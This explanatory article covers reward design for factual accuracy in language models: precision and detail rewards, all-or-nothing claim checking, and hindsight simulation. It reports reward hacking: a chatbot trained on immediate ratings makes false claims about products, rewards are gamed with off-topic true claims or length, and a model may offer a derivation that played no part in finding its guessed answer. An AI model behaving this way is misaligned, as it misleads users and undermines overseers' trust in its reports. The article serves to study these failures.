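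Lin and colleagues used the model's own writing because of the results of a pilot with the smaller Llama 2 7B. In the pilot, they trained the model to prefer biographies written with the help of a search engine to its own. The search-assisted biographies were more accurate, but the trained model, which had no search engine, became much less accurate. Its wrong facts rose to 34.9 per biography, from 22.0 before any fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that examples containing information a model doesn't have encourage it to write about things it doesn't know. A rater who rewards well-researched detail could unintentionally have the same effect.

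Rewarding precision, the share of claims that are correct, can make answers too short. If an answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them are correct, adding a claim that has a probability $p$ of being correct raises expected precision only when $p > F/T$. A model that is certain of one fact therefore maximizes expected precision by stating only that fact. "Lead is a metal" has perfect precision as an answer to the question about lead pipes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to reward detail and relevance as well.

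*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) gives a reward of this type. For an answer in the correct format, it combines three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids division by zero and means that an answer consisting of a single correct claim scores only 0.5. The second term rewards detail, with each further correct claim adding less than the one before. The third term comes from an AI judge, which decides whether the answer is better than one from the original model.

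The weight $\lambda$ matters a great deal. The table applies the first two terms to three invented answers.

| Answer | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision | Reward, λ = 0.05 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Moderate | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Exhaustive | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.90 | 1.08 |

The moderate answer wins at the lower weight, but the exhaustive answer wins at the higher one despite its ten errors. Giving credit for detail can bring back the problem that fact-checking was meant to solve. No formula can determine how many additional true statements make up for a false one, and in advice about drinking water, even one error may be too many.

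Another option is to reward an answer only if the checker finds no contradiction with the evidence. *Only Say What You Know* describes this all-or-nothing reward as sparse but robust. The reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims passes 35% of the time and one with twenty passes 12%. A checker that looks only for contradictions would pass a false claim that none of the retrieved documents mention.

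Other training methods use further judgments to correct for answers that are too short or too wordy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an AI judge to set a penalty for long-form answers, which is highest for those that contain only what the question needs and zero for rich, comprehensive ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises excessive length and keeps a preference reward model to maintain readability. Fact-checking in these systems supplements a judgment of overall quality, which can still be swayed by how thorough an answer looks.

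In a re-test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) found that several of these rewards don't track accuracy well. The FLAME reward ranked the base model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. The FactGRPO method could be gamed with true but off-topic claims, because its factual term outweighed its relevance term. The FAITH method gave credit for brevity. The paper concludes that the rewards it criticises credit length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that its benchmarks measure.

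Even a perfect claim checker would miss some faults. It can't penalise a missing warning unless someone has specified that the warning belongs in the answer. It also depends on the sources it retrieves, which can support a false claim, as with GopherCite's answer about Red Bull. And a list of true statements can mislead by emphasising the wrong ones, which Liang and colleagues counted as paltering.

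### Feedback after the outcome

In the shopping experiment, customers rated the chatbot before they knew whether the product had the feature they needed, and training on those ratings taught the chatbot to make false claims. Liang and colleagues also tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, as before. Another model simulates what happens next, and the customer learns, for example, that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution. The customer gives the rating used for training only after seeing this outcome.

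The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating about the product. An ordinary rating depends on what the customer expects, and a false claim can raise those expectations. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with immediate feedback and with hindsight feedback. Immediate feedback left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, with scores of −0.71 under PPO and −0.51 under DPO. With hindsight feedback, the average was +0.18 under both methods. Satisfaction immediately after the conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.41 under PPO, on a scale from −1 to 1; an honest chatbot often has to tell people that the cheapest television won't meet their needs.

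The human study compared two versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, with about 100 participants for each.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally straight after the conversation, although the honest one served them far better. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose it. Hindsight training also avoided some of the damage that immediate feedback did outside shopping. On the test of spotting invented answers, immediate feedback lowered accuracy from 57% to 50%, while the hindsight version scored 58%.

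The simulator doesn't have to be especially capable. Under PPO, the value to customers was +0.12 with Llama 2 7B as the simulator, compared with +0.18 with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation are tolerable as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot says, because the chatbot then gains nothing by misrepresenting the facts.

Even without an incentive to mislead, the simulator can be wrong. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of record, but a simulation of a family drinking boiled water from lead pipes has to reflect the fact that boiling doesn't remove the lead. If the model makes the same mistake as the chatbot, the simulated family stays healthy and the false claim gets a good rating.

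Some harms also take years to appear. In the paper's theory, each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ below 1. If rewards vary by at most $\Delta$ per step, looking $N$ steps ahead estimates the difference between two policies to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 1$, the error can be as large as 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.1 after 43. Enough hindsight can make the error as small as desired, but only if the simulator is accurate throughout. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough for complicated, multi-stage processes.

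Another limitation is that participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information. A chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product would therefore have kept its initial rating.

### Where answers can be checked

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties when a program can check the result. They now base rewards on such checks for mathematics problems with known solutions, code with tests, short factual questions and advanced science problems with a single final answer. An answer's length and confidence don't raise the reward if it depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one.

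Such rewards can still encourage guessing. In the short-question training described in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0.1 and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0. A model therefore gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 10%. For science problems, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding only the final answer teaches models to guess and then verify, because that always beats giving up. The reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching through possibilities. The paper leaves the training experiment that would test this conjecture to future work. If the conjecture is right, a model could present a neat derivation that played no part in finding the answer, and readers who checked only the answer would think the reasoning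 was sound. A formal proof checker avoids this problem by checking every step, but only for arguments written in its language.

Professional work is harder to reduce to a final answer. *JudgmentBench* notes that a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts and a weak one can win because the law clearly favors its side, so the verdict is a poor measure of the writing. Similarly, a patient may recover despite bad advice. Creative writing, explanations for beginners and summaries of a disputed question have no outcome that shows which version is better.

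Most requests mix the two. A program with a reliable source could establish that boiling doesn't remove lead, and check that the link goes to a page that mentions lead. Someone still has to decide whether a worried parent needs the whole explanation or just the name of a filter, and whether the advice to have the water tested should come first or last.
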